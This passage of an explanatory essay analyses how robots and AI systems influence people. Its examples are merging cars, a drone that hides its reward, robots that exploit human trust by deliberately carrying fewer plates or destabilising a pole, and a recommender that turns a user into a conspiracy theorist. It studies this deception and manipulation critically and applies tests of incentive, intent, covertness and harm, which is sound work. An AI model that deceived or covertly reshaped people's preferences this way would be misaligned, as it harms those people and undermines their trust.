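If drivers had known how often each car stopped, the car that stopped 60 per cent of the time would have received a reward of 0.8 per meeting, compared with 0.5 for the 75 per cent car and 0.2 for the 90 per cent car. With real drivers, the 60 per cent car did worse than the other two. Its average reward was negative, so it would also have done worse than a car that always stopped. Only about eight people met each type of car, so the exact averages are uncertain, but participants' estimates of how often a car would stop did settle faster for the more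 consistent cars.

Cars that stopped less than half the time benefited from being hard to predict. Drivers who knew how likely these cars were to stop would have pulled out in front of them and forced emergency stops. Real drivers misjudged that likelihood and also tended to stop anyway, so the cars received more reward than they would have with well-informed drivers.

### When each approach works

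Karabag and colleagues also prove a result about when being misread matters. It splits the two players' rewards into a shared part *C* and an opposed part *Z*:

$$U_L=C+Z,\qquad U_F=C-Z,$$

where $U_L$ is the leader's reward and $U_F$ the follower's. If *C* hardly varies, the players' interests are almost opposed. The leader can then use the lottery that is safest against an enemy, and a follower who misjudges the odds mostly hurts themselves. If *Z* hardly varies, the players want nearly the same thing. The leader can then always take the action that suits the follower best, which the follower can recognise after one meeting. In both cases, having to be inferred costs the leader at most twice the range of the part that hardly varies. (The second case also requires that the follower has a single best outcome and estimates the odds without bias.)

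Being readable matters most between these extremes. For the car and the pedestrian, *C* ranges over 4.5 points and *Z* over 5.5, so the theorem guarantees the car nothing better than −8, the worst outcome in the table. In 10,000 random games with partly shared interests, leaders that avoided randomness earned more on average over the first 45 meetings. After that, followers had learned enough for the more random strategies to do better.

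In the driving studies by Sagheb and colleagues, the car mostly lost whatever the driver gained, so their interests were almost completely opposed. Hiding information makes sense in such a game, but not for a car that is meant to get a pedestrian to wait because it is going to stop.

The drone is a mixed case, since both it and the person stood to gain by crossing first and to lose from a collision. In such cases, whether being readable helps the robot depends on what the person would learn about it. The merging example has the same structure. A driver who is unsure whether the robot will hold its course gives way less than one who is certain that it will, so uncertainty hurts a robot that always holds its course. But the unsure driver gives way more than one who is certain that the robot will retreat, so uncertainty helps a robot that always retreats.

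The Stackelberg drone was like the robot that retreats. It always gave way at the same distance, so people who learned this rule could take advantage of it. A robot therefore gains from being hard to understand only when people would treat it differently if they understood it. This is why concealment is useful to the robot and also a reason for concern about the person.

### Exploiting a person's trust

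*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) studies a robot that misleads people because its behavior seems easy to interpret. People often assume that a robot simply does what is best for its goal. If a robot asked to fetch two plates returns with one, they conclude that carrying plates is hard for it. A robot that can predict this conclusion can bring one plate on purpose to make people draw it.

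In one example, a robot and a person set a table in two rounds. Each can carry up to two plates per round, but they can't both carry in the same round. Each earns one point for every plate on the table at the end and loses points for carrying. The loss in each round is the square of the number of plates carried, multiplied by 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. The person doesn't know that the robot's multiplier is 0.2.

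| What the person assumes | Robot carries | Person carries | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the robot's cost | 2, then 2 | Nothing | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusts the robot's actions | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The trusting person infers from the single plate that the robot's cost factor is above one third, so they carry the rest. The robot gains 0.4, the person loses 2, and the table ends up one plate short.

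Suspicion doesn't always protect the person. Losey and Sadigh also model someone who knows that the robot may be acting for effect. If this person is already fairly sure that carrying is cheap for the robot, one plate doesn't change their mind, and the robot carries everything. If they start with almost no idea of the cost, one plate persuades them too, and they also get only 2. (A driver who hides θ from a robot that learns uses the same trick in reverse.)

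In another simulation, a person and the same kind of robot had to push a table to a goal. The robot first pulled it the wrong way, so the person concluded that the robot was reluctant to work and took over. Both ended up with lower costs than when the robot pushed normally. Losey and Sadigh call this misleading, but it may have helped because it was partly informative. The simulated person had started by estimating the robot's dislike of effort at about 0.1 when it was really about 5, and the robot's behaviour at least moved that estimate in the right direction.

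In another experiment, ten people balanced a simulated pole on a cart with a robot's help. One version of the robot always helped. The other first pushed the pole off balance, because part of its goal was to get the person more involved. People worked harder with the second robot (p < .001), but the pole stayed upright for less time (p < .05). They felt they understood both robots about equally well, but were much less inclined to think that the second was trying to keep the pole upright, even though that was also part of its goal. The survey also counted agreement that the robot's objective differed from theirs, which was partly right because the robot also aimed to involve them more.

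### Whether influence serves the person

A robot that hides nothing can still leave people worse off. In the merging example with θ = 1, the driver loses 0.5 when the robot leads, and does best when the robot doesn't merge.

In the mug handover that Dragan describes, the same leader-follower calculation has the opposite result because the robot's reward function is the person's own comfort, both at the handover and later. The robot can't gain unless the person does. On the road, the car's reward function differs from what the other driver wants.

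A designer could make the merging robot more considerate by adding the driver's reward to its own. With θ = 1, the robot would move in by 0.67 instead of 1. Its own reward would fall from 1 to 0.89, and the driver's loss would fall from 0.5 to 0.22. But this requires knowing how much the driver loses, and Wu and colleagues' proof implies that the robot can't infer it from the driver's reactions.

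The table shows three drivers, all with θ = 1. The second is driving in fog and is glad to have a car to follow, which adds *r* to the reward. The third hates it when a car cuts in, which subtracts 5*r*² from the reward.

| Driver | Response to a full merge | Driver's reward from a full merge | Robot's best move if both rewards count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.67 |
| Glad to have a car to follow | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
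| Hates being cut in on | 0.5 | −5.5 | 0.15 |

All three drivers respond identically to every move, so the robot can't tell from their driving, however much of it it observes, which it has helped and which it has harmed. The handover has the same problem. If a robot turned the mug to save itself effort and left people twisting their arms at the shelf, people who think only about the grip at the handover would take it just as readily. To find out, the robot would have to ask them or watch what happens afterwards.

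### Four tests for manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews definitions of manipulation and finds that four elements recur in them, namely incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The paper does not settle on one definition, but we can ask about each element when assessing a robot.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if its actions can raise its reward by changing that person's behaviour. For the merging car, this effect on reward is the second part of the planner's gradient, which goes through the driver. The drone has such an incentive too, because it moves forward faster when people wait. Carroll and colleagues describe hiding an incentive from a system by deliberately giving it a wrong model, in which its actions don't affect people. A planner that treats drivers as moving obstacles already has a model like this,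 which spares the driver in the merging example almost all of the loss.

Carroll and colleagues say a system intends an effect if we can understand it as planning for how that effect will serve its objective, a definition that doesn't require the system to have a mind. One test is whether the system would act differently if the effect disappeared. The merging robot passes this test because if θ were 0, the driver would never give way, and the robot would move in by 0.25 instead of 1. The drone's controller also passes, since its objective includes a bonus for the person's uncertainty.

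The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that are used "purposefully", so intent matters in law. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, argue that an intent test separates systematic manipulation from accidents. This test is harder to apply to a learned policy, such as the air hockey blocker's, which contains no explicit prediction for an investigator to read. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking instead at what the designers or users intended, what the product is for, or what effects someone could have foreseen. By the last standard, a company whose cars cut in thousands of times a day could have foreseen that drivers would brake.

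Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour. According to Carroll and colleagues, people who know about the influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. A driver can see a merging car coming and brakes because the alternative is worse, so the car's influence is closer to coercion than to manipulation. Coercion leaves the person's reasoning intact and relies on it, just as the nested optimisation relies on a best response.

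The drone is more covert, because its controller is designed to keep people from learning whether its reward penalises hitting them. Participants saw a demonstration beforehand, so they probably knew that the drone could give way, but they could not tell when it would. The robot with the pole was even more covert, because people felt they understood it but misjudged its goal. Covertness is hard to measure by asking people, because asking whether a machine changed their behaviour can itself prompt them to say yes. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman add that covertness is a useful sign of manipulation but can mislead. For example, the handover robot steers people's grips without their noticing, and they benefit from it.

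Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. For the merging car with θ = 1, the amount of harm therefore depends on what would have happened instead.

| What would have happened otherwise | Driver's reward in that case | Harm from the robot's merge |
|---|---|---|
| No car merges | 0 | 0.5 |
| A robot that expects no reaction merges | −0.03 | 0.47 |
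| The merging car and the driver choose at the same time | −0.125 | 0.375 |
| A human driver merges just as firmly | −0.5 | 0 |

The mathematics doesn't determine which comparison is right. The drone's harm to people was probably a few seconds of waiting and perhaps some unease, but the study measured how long the drone reversed, not how long people waited.

The ordinary merging car therefore meets the tests of incentive and intent. It may or may not cause harm, and it is fairly open. The drone's controller also involves concealment. Of the remedies for fading influence, hiding the robot's reward comes closest to manipulation. A car that punishes bullying also tries to make its influence last, but it honks so that drivers know why it is blocking the bridge.

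### The defence that people do the same

Human drivers influence one another all the time by edging into lanes, closing gaps and sometimes bluffing, and few people would call this manipulation. Sagheb and colleagues regard influence as inevitable when people and robots share space, and often necessary for them to coordinate smoothly. A car that never caused anyone to slow down might never join a busy road. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that if all intentional influence counted as manipulation, a program that chose maths exercises to help students learn would be manipulative by design.

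This is a good defence of influence, especially of the visible merge. If a human driver would have taken the same gap in the same way, the last row of the table applies and the robot has done no extra harm.

The comparison with human drivers is less convincing for how the robot chooses its move. Many drivers care at least a little about the people they cut in front of. Schwarting and colleagues' estimates of drivers' social value orientation, an angle describing how they weigh others' rewards against their own, fit that picture, although the angle may not measure character. The standard planner gives the other driver's reward no weight unless its designer adds some. A fleet also repeats the same choice everywhere its cars drive, while one pushy driver affects only the people nearby.

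The comparison between robots and people is weakest when the robot is deliberately unpredictable. Sagheb and colleagues point out that human drivers naturally vary their timing, steering and acceleration, and they want robots to vary theirs in a similar way. But people mostly vary because they can't repeat themselves exactly, while the robot varies on purpose to keep people from learning what it will do.

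### When the robot changes what people want

So far, we have treated the driver's reward as a fixed standard. But robots may help change what people want. Sagheb and colleagues warn that cars that repeatedly cut in may make human drivers more aggressive. If a robot changes what someone wants, we have to decide whether to judge it by what they wanted before or after the change.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual decision model so that θ changes over time and can depend on what the system does. In its main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each moment and plans at least three steps ahead, it will convert him because the later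 ratings outweigh the first, even though he would originally have wanted it never to start.

A driver can present the same problem. Suppose robots always merge fully, and after months of close but harmless merges, a driver's θ falls from 1 to 0.25. The driver now gives way by 0.2 instead of 0.5. The table shows how the driver would rate the two responses to a merge under the old θ and the new one.

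| Driver's behaviour | Rated by the old driver (θ = 1) | Rated by the new driver (θ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, *b* = 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.31 |
| Changed, *b* = 0.2 | −0.68 | −0.2 |

Each version prefers its own behaviour. A robot that maximised the driver's reward as felt at the time would choose the change, which raises that reward from −0.5 to −0.2. A robot that maximised the driver's original reward would avoid it. A robot that maximised only its own reward would choose to make the driver more nervous, because a driver with θ = 4 gives way by 0.8, which raises the robot's reward from 1 to 1.84.

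Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, and find a flaw in each.

| The system maximises | Main problem |
|---|---|
| What the person wants at each moment | It can gain by changing what the person wants |
| What the person wants at the end | It can ignore every earlier objection |
| What the person wanted at the start | It can lock in old wants |
| What the person would have come to want without the system | It can't help the person improve on that |
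| Current wants, with no influence on wants allowed | It may have almost nothing left to do |
| Current wants, one step ahead | It can still influence people quickly, and is less capable |
| One set of wants that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose that set |
| Only what every set of wants prefers to inaction | It may be able to do nothing |

Planning over a shorter period doesn't prevent all unwanted influence either. A robot that plans for a single merge gains nothing by spending months changing how drivers behave. But clickbait wins a click immediately, and only a system that plans further ahead accounts for people later losing trust in its recommendations.

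The last and most cautious objective in the table allows influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system. A maths tutor could meet this objective if students approved of it both before and after learning. The merging car does not meet it, because a driver with any θ above 0 would rather the car stayed out of the lane. To meet it, the car would have to wait for a gap so large that nobody needed to react.

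Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct objective, but point out that people usually help one another acceptably without one. The 2023 paper on manipulation suggests asking people beforehand how they want a system to influence them, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. The driver in the table would need to be asked both times, because they would object to the change beforehand but approve of it afterwards.
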